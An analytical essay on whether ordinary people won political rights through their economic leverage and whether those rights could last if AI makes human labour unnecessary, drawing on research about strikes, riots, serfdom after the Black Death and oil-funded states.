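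Governments face competitors too. If one country kept its workers and grew by 3% a year, while a rival with an equally large economy replaced its own workers with machines and grew by 5%, the rival's economy would be 78% larger than the first country's after 30 years. The first country might then struggle to defend itself. A treaty could set common limits on automation, but governments able to agree on that might also be able to agree on things that harmed their citizens.

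Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and have not measured how strong these pressures will be. Their argument applies only where AI is cheaper or better than people. In those cases, more rivals would probably speed up the replacement of people, since each firm or state would have more competitors to fear.

### When part of the elite breaks away

Popular anger may succeed only with help from elites. Peter Turchin, who studies the causes of revolutions, argued in a blog post on AI that the masses cannot make a revolution without "counter-elites", members of the elite or frustrated candidates for it who break away and organise the discontented. In a comment below the post, he wrote that mass movements and dissident elites achieve change in combination.

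Turchin uses horses to illustrate why social power matters. Between 1900 and 1960, cars and tractors helped reduce the US horse population from 21 million to 3 million. Horses were strong but had no social power, so their disappearance caused hardly any disturbance. He expects AI to be more disruptive because it threatens educated workers, who have the skills and connections to organise. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 by 2010, and Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. Early automation might therefore give angry workers leaders.

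His examples of revolutionary lawyers include Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. We can't learn from a list of famous leaders how often uprisings fail with such people and how often they fail without them. Lenin and Castro also built one-party states, so a breakaway elite may help people remove a government without giving them any control over the next one.

Turchin's claim combines the two checks. The dissidents provide leadership and perhaps some of the state's own forces, while the crowd provides the numbers they lack. If the government has a strength of 50, the dissidents 45 and the crowd 10, the dissidents cannot win without the crowd and have good reason to promise it something. If machines then multiply the strength of both elite factions by ten, the government has 500 and the dissidents 450, and the crowd's 10 can no longer close the gap. The elite is as divided as before, but neither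 faction gains much by offering ordinary people a share of power.

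## Whether workers' leverage won political rights

If elites share power because they need ordinary people, then people should have gained rights when they became more useful or harder to replace. Two periods are good tests of this claim. Over the last 150 years, industry gave workers the power to halt much of the economy, and democracy spread. In the fourteenth century, a plague made labour scarce across Europe within a few years. The modern evidence mostly supports the claim, though some of it suggests that elites shared power because they feared revolt rather than because they needed workers. The medieval evidence is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the claim.

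### Workers who could stop production

The sociologist Adaner Usmani thinks democracy came from poor people's ability to disrupt the economy that makes others rich. In a 2018 article, which he summarised in Marxist Sociology Blog's *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2019), he argues that owners start with an advantage over workers. A government needs revenue and therefore investment, which an owner can withhold without anyone's help, while workers have to act together. Workers narrow the gap when they have scarce skills, hold jobs in key industries or share a large workplace.

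Usmani measured this capacity by the share of working-age people with jobs in manufacturing, mining, construction or transport, where the labour movement has traditionally been strongest. He compared dozens of countries over much of the modern period and found that, other things equal, a country became more democratic as this share grew. A strong landlord class held democracy back. These two factors predicted democracy more consistently than education, inequality or having democratic neighbours, though he found some evidence for all three.

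The measure counts jobs rather than strikes. Countries with more miners and dockers also tend to have bigger towns and more newspapers, so some of the apparent effect may be due to other changes that came with industry. The measure also combines two conditions that need not go together. A mine owner needs his miners, and the miners can organise easily because they work side by side. We can't tell from Usmani's numbers whether workers the elite needed just as much, but who were scattered across the countryside, would have done as well.

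In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) recorded which social group dominated each major movement against a government in about 150 countries from 1900 to 2006. They compared what followed each group's movements with what followed other movements and with what happened where there was no movement. Democracy followed more often when industrial workers dominated. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed, and peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform.

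In a companion article, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), the three political scientists give the credit to unions, international labour networks and social democratic parties, which help workers coordinate. They contrast Tunisia, where organised labour was part of the coalition that led the country to democracy after the Arab Spring uprisings of 2010 and 2011, with Egypt, where the movement drew mainly on urban professionals and failed. The main difficulty is that workers may join a movement once a government is already weak. That weakness would then explain both the protest and the democracy that followed.

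Industry may also affect how people resist. In *Manufacturing Dissent*, Butcher and Svensson (2016) analysed the outbreak of violent and nonviolent campaigns worldwide from 1960 to 2006, and of major protests in Africa from 1990 to 2009. Nonviolent campaigns were more likely to begin where manufacturing made up more of GDP. They argue that factories bring together people from different regions and ethnic groups and tie them to an economy that the state relies on, which gives them something to withhold. Peace Science Digest's summary of the study puts the increase in Africa at roughly 15% for even a slight rise in manufacturing, but describes the results there as less pronounced.

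Butcher and Svensson explain why campaigns start, but not whether they win anything. Even the start of a campaign is hard to predict. In *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015) used similar conditions to forecast the uprisings of 2011 and 2012, with mixed success, and concluded that researchers should pay more attention to what activists choose to do.

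The effect of protest has also changed over time. *Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) studies campaigns from 1900 to 2019 with at least 1,000 participants, using a statistical model that lets their effect vary over time. Mass campaigns made a transition to democracy more likely only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, and the effect peaked in the late 1990s. For most of the twentieth century, they made a dictator more likely to lose office without making democracy more likely to follow.

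Protest became most effective when industrial employment was already falling in many rich countries, which fits poorly with the view that workers' leverage mostly explains the spread of political rights. This doesn't directly contradict Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, since the campaigns include every kind of protester. But it suggests that the same pressure can bring democracy in one decade but not in the next. Marianne Dahl and colleagues think the explanation may lie in rulers' incentives to reform and in the international environment. The end of the Cold War is an obvious candidate, because many dictators lost a foreign patron.

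### Riots and the Reform Act of 1832

In 1830, at most 3% of the English population could vote, and of the large new industrial cities outside London, only Liverpool had its own members of Parliament. That August, farm labourers in Kent began riots that spread along the roads through much of the countryside. The Swing riots, named after a mythical Captain Swing, are best known for the destruction of threshing machines, which were taking over work that labourers relied on in winter. The general election of spring 1831 was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform.

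Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby had swung further towards the reformers, the Whigs and Radicals, since the election of 1830. On the simplest estimate, the riots explain about half of the reformers' gains.

Riots might have broken out where support for reform was growing anyway. Aidt and Franck therefore used travel time by road from Sevenoaks, near where the first riots took place, to predict how many riots each constituency would have. This method and a comparison of similar constituencies gave effects two to five times as large as the simplest estimate, enough to explain the entire swing. Reassuringly, the riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. The method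 assumes that closeness to Sevenoaks affected the vote only through the riots. But Sevenoaks is also close to London, so political news and reforming ideas may have spread along some of the same roads.

The rioters themselves gained very little. The Whig government put down the riots by force, and its Reform Act gave the vote to men with property above a certain value. The electorate grew from 2–3% of the population to 4–6%, but farm labourers still could not vote.

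The riots also do not show that anyone needed the labourers' work. Men who smash machines to keep their jobs are in a poor position to strike. The rioters frightened voters because they could burn barns, so the study supports Acemoglu and Robinson's argument about fear of revolution much better than it supports the argument from dependence.

Even that fear may have mattered less inside Parliament. Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* analyses the vote of 22 March 1831, which the reform bill survived by 302 votes to 301. For each member, they measured violent unrest near his constituency, petitions and peaceful meetings about reform, and what he stood to gain or lose from the bill.

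Rural riots had no detectable influence on how members voted. Urban violence had some, but petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more, and members from counties that would gain seats were also more likely to support the bill. Most members did not live in their constituencies, which may explain why the riots influenced local voters but not them. Aidt and Franck estimate that urban violence, agitation and self-interest each changed enough votes to matter, but the majority was a single vote, so almost any influence would look decisive.

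The prime minister, Earl Grey, said his reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". He may have believed it, but the claim was also a good way to persuade nervous landowners. His party had wanted to give the vote to propertied men long before the riots, partly because it expected them to support aristocratic Whigs. That fits Lizzeri and Persico's view that members of the elite can gain from a wider franchise.

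Fear of revolt is hard to measure because a government that gives way early may never face one. Aidt and Peter Jensen studied two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938, treating revolutions in neighbouring countries as a sign of danger at home. They found that suffrage reform tended to follow these revolutions, while economic modernisation explained little. But revolutions abroad spread ideas as well as fear. The economist Roger Congleton, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), says that reforms between 1830 and 1930 nearly always passed under existing constitutional rules, and that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform.

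Unrest can even reduce the representation people get. In the 1860s, the Russian government created local assemblies in which peasants had some representation. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) compared the number of seats peasants received in each district with how often they had rebelled in the previous decade, and found that they received fewer seats where there had been more unrest. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory allows for this, since an elite can more credibly promise ordinary concessions, instead of political rights, to people who can threaten it often. A frightened government might also prefer not to give its opponents a platform.

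### Soldiers and taxes on the rich

A government's dependence on ordinary people is clearer when it drafts millions of men into a mass army. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, uses data on 19 countries from 1816 to 2000 to compare how inheritance tax rates changed in countries that mobilised for mass warfare and in countries that did not. Mobilisation led to much heavier taxes on large fortunes, whereas extending the vote made little difference.

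Income taxes changed in a similar way. The top rate in the United States rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage attribute such increases to the argument that if the state conscripted poor men's labour, fairness required it to conscript rich men's wealth too, particularly when some of the rich were making money from the war.

One objection is that governments at war tax the rich because they need money and the rich have it. Scheve and Stasavage reply that wars with smaller armies also had to be paid for but did not have the same effect on taxes. They may still have trouble separating the effect of fairness from that of the need for money, since the wars with the largest armies were also exceptionally expensive.

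Their evidence also concerns taxes, and conscripts can win a tax on their employers without gaining any say over the next war. Aidt and Jensen found some signs that war brought suffrage reform. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30 in February 1918, before the First World War had ended. But many of the women who had worked in the munitions factories were under 30 and did not get the vote. If it had been a reward for indispensable work, they should have been among the first to receive it.

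### Scarce labour after the Black Death

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351. With fewer people to work the fields, each surviving peasant was worth more to a landlord. In western Europe, peasants seem to have benefited from this leverage. English landowners tried to hold wages at their old level with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, but wages rose anyway, and serfdom had almost disappeared from England by about 1500.

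Landlords east of the river Elbe also needed workers, but they responded by taking away peasants' freedom. From the fifteenth century onwards, lords in Prussia, Poland and Bohemia increased compulsory labour and restricted peasants' right to leave. Russia's legal code of 1649 removed the time limit on recovering runaway peasants. A theory that workers gain rights because they are needed cannot explain both England and Russia.

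The economist Evsey Domar thought scarce labour should normally lead to bondage. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), he argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no farm work cannot all exist together. If land is plentiful, free peasants will farm for themselves rather than work for a wage that leaves the landowner a profit. The landowner can live off the land only if the government ties the peasants to it. Domar developed this idea to explain Russia, where the state had conquered enormous, thinly populated lands, and he admitted that it did not fit western Europe after the plague.

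The historian Robert Brenner argued instead in *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976) that population could not be the deciding factor, since a fall in population was followed by freedom in one region and serfdom in another. He attributed the difference to the balance of power between lords and peasants. Western villages had long experience of managing common land and resisting their lords together. In much of the east, lords had led the settlement of new land, and villages had weaker institutions of their own.

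Historians have disputed Brenner's account ever since. Eastern Europe also had a growing grain export trade and fewer strong towns to shelter runaways, and either could explain much of the difference. The timing is a problem too, because eastern serfdom hardened over two or three centuries and the plague was only one of several causes of the labour shortage. The comparison is quite strong evidence that scarce labour alone was not enough to free people, though it is poor evidence for any single explanation of serfdom.

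### When scarcity makes force pay

The model in Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) can produce both outcomes. A landlord promises a peasant a payment after a good harvest and threatens a punishment after a bad one. The deal has to be good enough to keep the peasant from leaving. If the landlord pays guards to catch runaways, leaving becomes less attractive, so he can promise a smaller payment. He saves that money only when the harvest is good, which happens more often when the peasant works hard. Guards are therefore worth more to a landlord who wants more effort.

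A shortage of workers has two opposing effects on how much a landlord gains from guards. Each peasant has more land to work, so his effort produces more. The landlord therefore wants more effort and gains more from guards. But if other employers are also short of workers, the peasant has better places to go. The landlord then has to promise more for the same effort, so he settles for less of it and the guards save him less.

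Write *P* for the value of a good harvest and *u* for what the peasant could get by leaving if there were no guards. In a simple version of the model, where money is worth the same to the peasant however much he has, the amount of force the landlord uses rises with

*P* − *u*.

The numbers below are invented, but they show how one plague could have opposite results.

| | Value of a good harvest (*P*) | What a peasant could get by leaving (*u*) | Difference | Force compared with before |
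|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 100 | 40 | 60 | – |
| After it, with nowhere better to go | 130 | 42 | 88 | More |
| After it, with towns and other lords bidding | 130 | 90 | 40 | Less |

A peasant in the middle row can end up worse off than before the plague, even though his landlord needs him more. His alternatives have improved by only 2, and the extra guards may easily take away more than that.

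The model does not prove that towns made the difference in Europe. It mostly leaves out collective resistance, which Brenner thought decisive, though making force more expensive in the model could account for some of it. The earlier calculation of leverage, in which an elite concedes no more than repression would cost, is another reason for caution. The plague raised what landlords in both regions would lose without their peasants, but repression seems to have remained cheaper in the east.

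Landlords who needed large workforces were often among the strongest opponents of democracy in modern times too. Usmani suggests this was partly because they relied on undemocratic laws to keep workers in place. In *Landowners and Democracy*, Michael Albertus measured the share of each country's population since 1930 that worked in agriculture and depended on an employer or landlord for access to land. Where that share was high, democracy was historically weaker and less stable. The relationship changed around the 1970s, when many landowners had come to fear that dictators would confiscate their land and began to see some advantages in a constitution.

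Being needed brought people rights mainly when they could also leave, organise or resist. English peasants could run away to a town or another manor, miners could shut the pit together, and conscripts were armed. Industrial workers may have been so successful at winning rights in the modern studies because industry gave them several of these advantages at once, and their employers could not do without them.

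### Rulers who misjudged their position

All these explanations assume that elites weighed their options and decided to share power. Daniel Treisman doubts that most did. In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), he examined the history of every transition to democracy since 1800 and classified each one by what the rulers were trying to achieve. Deliberate choice could explain at most a third of the cases. In about two-thirds, rulers were trying to keep power and lost it through their own errors.

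Some rulers called elections they expected to win. Others started wars, as Argentina's military government did in 1982 when it invaded the Falkland Islands, lost to Britain within weeks and then collapsed. Rulers also began limited reforms and lost control of them, ignored unrest until it overthrew them, or chose a successor who turned out to be a democrat. Treisman thinks overconfidence caused many of these mistakes.

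Treisman's classification depends on judging what rulers intended, and historians often disagree about that. Workers' leverage can still matter when a ruler errs. A ruler who ignores a general strike and falls has made a mistake, but it brings him down only because the strikers had the power to hurt him. His findings are most damaging to the idea that elites grant the vote as a calculated bargain, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. They also make democratization harder to predict, because a country with powerful workers might wait decades for its ruler to make a mistake that leads to democracy.

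Rulers who expect to lose power can still limit their losses. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, Albertus and Victor Menaldo use evidence from around the world since 1800 to show that outgoing regimes often write the constitutions of the democracies that replace them. They protect themselves with legal immunity, appointed legislators, favourable electoral systems and rules that require large majorities for change. A country can therefore count as a success in a statistical study of democracy while its old elite keeps much of its power.

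### Schools before votes

Kulveit and colleagues count schools among the things people gained by being useful, as do Drago and Laine. Agustina Paglayan's research supports part of this argument but casts doubt on the idea that schooling was a concession to the people who received it.

*The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021) uses data on 109 countries over about 200 years to compare changes in primary school enrolment after democratisation with trends in countries that did not democratise. On average, democracy made little or no difference to enrolment. State-run primary schooling began about a century before democracy, and in three-quarters of the countries that democratised, most children already had access to it. Democracy expanded schooling where the majority had previously lacked it, but such cases were rare.

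Paglayan thinks many rulers built schools to teach obedience. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), she found that governments tended to expand primary schooling after internal conflicts frightened them. After Chile's 1859 civil war, the government expanded schooling more in provinces that had rebelled than in those that had stayed loyal.

The rulers in this account did depend on ordinary people's obedience, and they responded by trying to secure it more easily. Enrolment rates also reveal little about what happens in the classroom, and rulers may have wanted skilled workers as well as docile ones. But anyone who counts schools as evidence of popular leverage has to explain why autocrats were building them before most people could vote. Learning to read may have helped people organise later, which would be another result that rulers hadn't planned.

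### What an elite stands to lose from elections

The political scientist Carles Boix tries to combine several of these causes in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021). He starts from the fact that somebody loses every election. Democracy lasts only if the losers would rather accept the result than endure what it would take to impose a dictatorship.

Suppose a rich minority has an income of 100. Under democracy the majority taxes away 40, which leaves 60. Under a dictatorship the minority would avoid the tax but spend 45 on keeping everyone else from power, which leaves 55, so it accepts elections. It would prefer dictatorship if inequality grew and voters demanded 50, or if better surveillance cut the cost of keeping others from power to 25. But if the rich could easily move their wealth abroad, voters might only manage to tax 20, and the minority would prefer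 democracy again.

Boix adds that people mind taxes less as they get richer, so economic growth should make an elite more tolerant of democracy. In this scheme, workers' leverage matters mainly because it affects the cost of excluding them, which would include output lost to strikes, and their wages, which influence how much voters want to redistribute.

Boix reads industrial history differently from Usmani. The first factories needed huge numbers of unskilled workers, yet wages stayed low and only well-to-do men, if anyone, could vote. Boix thinks the inequality and conflict of that period made full democracy impossible. Later factories needed semi-skilled and skilled workers, whose wages rose. In the North Atlantic economies, the Gini coefficient fell from about 0.5 in the late nineteenth century to about 0.3 by the middle decades of the twentieth, and democracy became secure.

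Usmani argues that workers won democracy because they could hurt the rich, while Boix argues that the rich could tolerate democracy because they had less to fear from it. Both could be true, but Boix expects inequality to make democracy less likely, whereas Usmani found some evidence that more unequal countries were more likely to democratise. Ansell and Samuels offer one possible way to reconcile them by separating unequal incomes from unequal landholding.

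Boix counts 69 collapses of democracy between 1800 and 2007. Half occurred in countries with an income per person below $2,500, and another third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000. None occurred above $10,000. He therefore considers a complete breakdown of democracy unlikely in rich countries, even if AI makes them much more unequal. He may be too confident, since Marianne Dahl and colleagues point to more recent research that finds a risk of autocracy even in high-income democracies.

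Boix considers two versions of automation. In the more likely one, AI replaces everyone except highly skilled workers. In the other, it replaces all labour, and the owners of capital receive all the income from production. In both, rich countries become richer on average and owners can move digital assets across borders more easily than factories, which should make them less afraid of voters. Inequality has the opposite effect, as does the loss of a common interest in education. Firms that need only a fraction of the workforce may resist paying to train the rest, who may then demand money instead of schools.

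He puts a good deal of faith in elections as a corrective. Politicians who want votes have a reason to retrain workers, tax the winners or even block a technology. This works only if politicians answer to voters, and money may already be making them less accountable. The richest 0.01% of American households supplied 10–15% of contributions to federal campaigns until the early 1990s, but 40% in 2012. They gave roughly as much as unions in the 1980s and four times as much by 2012.

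Boix is more pessimistic about poorer countries, which could lose factories to richer ones, and about dictatorships, where AI can help the government identify opponents and repress them selectively. A country with strong courts and an active civil society can pass laws against such uses before its government relies on them. A dictator's opponents would first have to force him to accept limits, and AI may make that harder.

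## Whether rights last where governments do not need workers or taxpayers

Workers may have needed leverage to win the vote but not to keep it. If courts, parties and elections are strong enough by themselves, ordinary people could keep their rights after machines take over their work. If these institutions are too weak, those rights might last only until a government has a reason to withdraw them.

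The closest real cases are governments funded mostly by oil, which need their citizens' work and taxes much less than other governments do. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil harms democracy, and the answer seems to differ between dictatorships and established democracies.

### Governments that live on oil

Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. A rent is income far above the cost of production, and a rentier state gets a large part of its income as rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi later added that the state must receive the rents directly, and that only a few people help to generate them while the majority just distribute or use them. Seven governments in the Middle East and North Africa, including those of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya, have at times drawn more than half their revenue from oil.

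Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on rentier states with Beblawi, argued that people who pay little or no tax are less likely to demand a say in government. Scholars of the region reversed the slogan of the American Revolution to "no representation without taxation". Suppose a government spends 100 a year. If it raises 90 from taxes, people who refuse to pay can deprive it of most of its budget, so it might offer them a parliament in return for their consent. If oil brings in 90, the same refusal costs it only 10.

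Oil money can also pay for public jobs and subsidies that make people less inclined to demand change, or for police and soldiers who stop them from demanding it. Some scholars think governments in the region used oil money in the 1970s to break up independent associations and replace them with ones they controlled, though Ruth First found no consistent policy of that kind against businessmen in Libya.

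These explanations imply different kinds of dependence. A ruler funded by oil needs little tax revenue, but if he spends heavily on subsidies, he evidently still needs the public to tolerate him. If he relies on force instead, he still needs the people who use it for him.

The link between taxes and representation may also be weaker than the slogan "no taxation without representation" implies. John Waterbury, a political scientist who studied the Middle East, saw little evidence that taxpayers there had ever demanded that governments account for how they spent tax revenue. Heavy taxes provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but the rebels did not press for democracy.

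### Measuring the effect of oil

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that countries more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, and allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. He estimated that being as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy.

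Food exports did not have this effect, and if anything went with slightly more democracy. This fits the argument from dependence, because farming employs many people and most of the proceeds go to private growers. Metals and other minerals fit it less well. Research from 2001 suggested that they harmed democracy as much as oil did, but later research has mostly found the effect for oil alone, even though mines also employ few people and often earn large rents.

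Ross also tested possible reasons for oil's effect on democracy. The estimated effect shrank by 17% when he accounted for how much governments relied on personal and corporate taxes, by 7% when he accounted for government spending, and by 6% when he accounted for military spending, so most of it remained unexplained. Higher taxes went with more democracy a year later, but the link faded when he allowed two or three years, so people seem to respond to a new tax quickly or not at all.

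The main weakness of this design is that oil countries differ from others in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy even without it. Comparing each country only with itself at other times removes the influence of anything about the country that stays the same. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

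Haber and Menaldo (2011) centred *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* on that comparison and extended the data back to 1800. They examined whether each of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals became less democratic as its resource income rose. Only eight did. In 19, democracy and resource income tended to rise together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Their statistical tests across all countries also found no sign that resources sustained dictatorship.

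*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data to argue that this conclusion was wrong for recent decades. Its first objection is that oil countries should be compared with other countries, not only with their own past. Suppose oil countries rise from 30 to 40 on a 100-point scale of democracy while other countries rise from 30 to 60. Anyone who looks only at the oil countries will see progress and conclude that oil is harmless, even though those countries have fallen 20 points behind the others.

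Their second objection is that most of the two centuries contains little information about oil states. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the late 1960s. Then oil-producing governments renegotiated contracts and seized the companies' assets, mostly between 1973 and 1976. By one estimate, their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. If oil protects rulers by freeing them from the need for taxpayers, it should have begun to do so only when they received the money.

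The table gives the chance that a country would become democratic in any one year.

| Period | Oil income under $100 per person | Over $100 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% | 1.22% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

A dictatorship that faced the odds in the bottom row for all 22 years would have had a 56% chance of becoming democratic if it had little or no oil, 29% if its oil income was over $100 per person, and 15% if it was over $500.

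The timing fits the argument from dependence well, but there is another possible explanation for the figures in the table. The rate for oil producers in general hardly changed after 1980, while the rate for everyone else more than doubled. Oil producers missed a worldwide wave of democratisation, and may have done so for some other reason. Six of the eleven countries that already had significant oil income in 1960 border the Persian Gulf. Andersen and Ross control for how democratic each region was and for each country's lasting features, and still find that oil held democracy back, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause.

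The size of the effect depends on the assumed starting year. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person, a fairly large difference between countries, lowers a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. These averages are a poor guide to whether any particular government will hold an election. An average loss of five points could mean that every country became slightly less free or that a few dictatorships survived when they would otherwise have fallen.

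In his review *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2013) reported that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. He cited a pooled analysis of 29 studies that found oil had a harmful effect overall, but acknowledged that researchers still disagreed about how oil causes this effect.

Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that even this overstates the case, and that any curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, those in Africa have mostly made some progress towards democracy and then stalled, and those in Southeast Asia have split between democracies and durable dictatorships. Indonesia and Mexico, both major oil producers, democratised at the end of the twentieth century.

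Smith and Waldner also suspect that the small Gulf monarchies distort the statistics through survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. Qatar and Bahrain each count as an example of an oil-rich autocracy, but a tiny monarchy that a larger neighbour absorbed would not appear in a list of the world's states. When they correct for this, they find no evidence of a political resource curse.

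The evidence for a resource curse is weaker than the popular idea suggests. Oil money has probably helped some dictators stay in power since the 1970s, most clearly around the Gulf, but it does not make dictatorship inevitable.

### Democracies that find oil

Most of this evidence concerns governments that never granted rights, not governments that took them away. Andersen and Ross note that in other studies oil kept dictatorships from becoming democratic but had no average effect on existing democracies. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

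The difference makes sense if oil money works by preventing opposition from forming. A dictator can buy off or break up groups while they are still small. An elected government that finds oil already faces rival parties, independent courts and newspapers, and the opposition can expect to control the money if it wins an election.

Norway is the usual example of a country that has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who advised the finance ministry, points out that it also had capable officials, little corruption, a working legal system and active news media. He finds it hard to say how far other countries could copy Norway. By 2025 the fund that invests its oil income was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each inhabitant.

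Norway's government has always needed its people. Oil supplies about 30% of its revenue, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia, so most of the budget still comes from elsewhere. Norway's experience shows that a democracy can receive an enormous windfall without losing its institutions, but not whether those institutions would survive if the government no longer needed taxpayers at all.

The same problem affects the broader finding that oil does less damage in rich countries. Ross calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people began exporting $10 billion of oil a year. It would lose 0.93 points on the ten-point scale if its initial income were $800 per person, but only 0.16 if it were $8,000. But the new oil would make up about 38% of the poorer country's economy and about 6% of the richer one's. Rich countries may have been harmed less mainly because oil was a small part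 of what they produced, whereas machines that did most of the work would account for a very large part.

Venezuela is a more worrying example than Norway. Terry Lynn Karl, who studied oil states, argued that oil helped keep Venezuela a fairly stable democracy for decades. Its democracy later broke down under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro, even though the country still had oil. Oil can help some democracies and harm others even if its average effect is zero.

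*Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that the region's dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil. Boix's account of what the rich stand to lose from elections suggests a possible reason. A rich minority would prefer dictatorship if elections would cost it 40 in taxes and keeping everyone else from power would cost it only 30. If oil paid for half of what voters wanted, the tax would fall to 20, and the minority would accept elections.

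In this example, a government's independence from taxpayers makes democracy safer, the opposite of what the rentier theory predicts. But the rich have less to fear from voters only because the state owns the oil. If the rich owned the source of the new income, voters would have more reason to tax it and the rich would have more reason to resist.

A windfall can also raise the value of holding office, which makes defeat harder to accept. In a simple example, a losing party can fight for office now or wait for the next election, with an even chance of winning either way. Fighting costs 30, and waiting reduces the value of office by a tenth. If office is worth 100, fighting is worth 20 on average and waiting is worth 45, so the party waits. If oil raises the value of office to 1,000, fighting is worth 470 and waiting is worth 450, so the party fights. A fund that stops the winners from spending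 the money at once may therefore protect savings and also make losing parties more willing to accept defeat.

### Benefits without a vote

Not all oil-rich dictators neglect their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Each country had kept the same ruler since the 1970s, when both were desperately poor. In Oman, deaths per thousand young children fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, deaths per thousand infants fell from 263 to 109 over the same period.

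A ruler's need for workers does not explain very well why Oman's rulers shared more of their money than Equatorial Guinea's, since neither government relied on its citizens for most of its income. Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity in such states to the threat of revolt, which made the ruling families of most Gulf monarchies, especially Oman's, willing to share. An elite that faced no such threat could keep the rents for a small circle, as Equatorial Guinea's did.

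The comparison supports the broader version of the argument from dependence, in which rulers need people's obedience as well as their work. But Omanis received hospitals without gaining the power to replace their sultan. People who fear an intelligence curse add that a government could withdraw such benefits once the danger of revolt had passed, as the elite could in Acemoglu and Robinson's model after offering the poor money instead of the vote. They also argue that better surveillance and autonomous weapons might remove the danger altogether.

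Diversification is another way out of the resource curse, since a government that expects its oil income to fall has a reason to make its citizens productive. Saudi Arabia has tried to encourage private business under a plan called Vision 2030 and has reformed its treatment of women in the same period. The timing suggests a connection, but the kingdom has remained an absolute monarchy, and its rulers may have wanted more people to work without wanting to give them the vote.

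Jordan is a better example of political change when outside income falls. It has little oil, but it received a great deal of foreign aid and money sent home by Jordanians working abroad. Laurie Brand argued that a drop in both during the 1980s increased the pressure for political representation. If she is right, citizens can regain some leverage over their government when outside income falls.

### Keeping rights without working

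People in democracies normally keep the vote when they retire or become too disabled to work, even if they produce nothing and pay little tax. This is good evidence against the idea that governments respect the rights only of people who are individually useful to them.

The fact that disabled people can vote is weaker evidence about a society in which nobody is useful to the government, because disabled people, like pensioners, have working relatives who would probably object if the government took away their vote. If machines replaced those relatives too, everyone would have the same interest in keeping their rights, but nobody could defend them by going on strike.

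The survival of rich democracies, which reassures Boix, is stronger evidence that rights could last. Wealth alone is probably not the reason, since Kuwait has long been rich without becoming a democracy. Ronald Inglehart, who studied how economic growth changes people's values, thought that development helps democracy by producing educated citizens who can organise and specialised workers who can bargain with elites. Automation could remove workers' bargaining power while preserving the wealth and even the education. The historical record cannot show how much each of these matters, because nearly all rich democracies have had all three.

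Institutions can nevertheless last for reasons unrelated to production. A general who considers supporting a coup has to guess what other generals, judges and officials will do. If he expects most of them to obey the constitution, breaking it is a serious risk, so he obeys too, which gives the others a reason to expect obedience. This can continue long after people have forgotten why the rule began. But one successful violation can end it suddenly by changing what people expect others to do.

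Rights can therefore look secure while the risk to them is rising. Suppose a democracy that needs its workers has a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, and one that does not need them has a 1% chance. The first has a 95% chance of lasting fifty years, and the second has about a 61% chance. So if a single country survives for half a century, as Norway has since it found oil, we learn little about which risk it faced. The difference would still matter a great deal over time, because about half of the democracies with the higher risk would collapse within 69 years.

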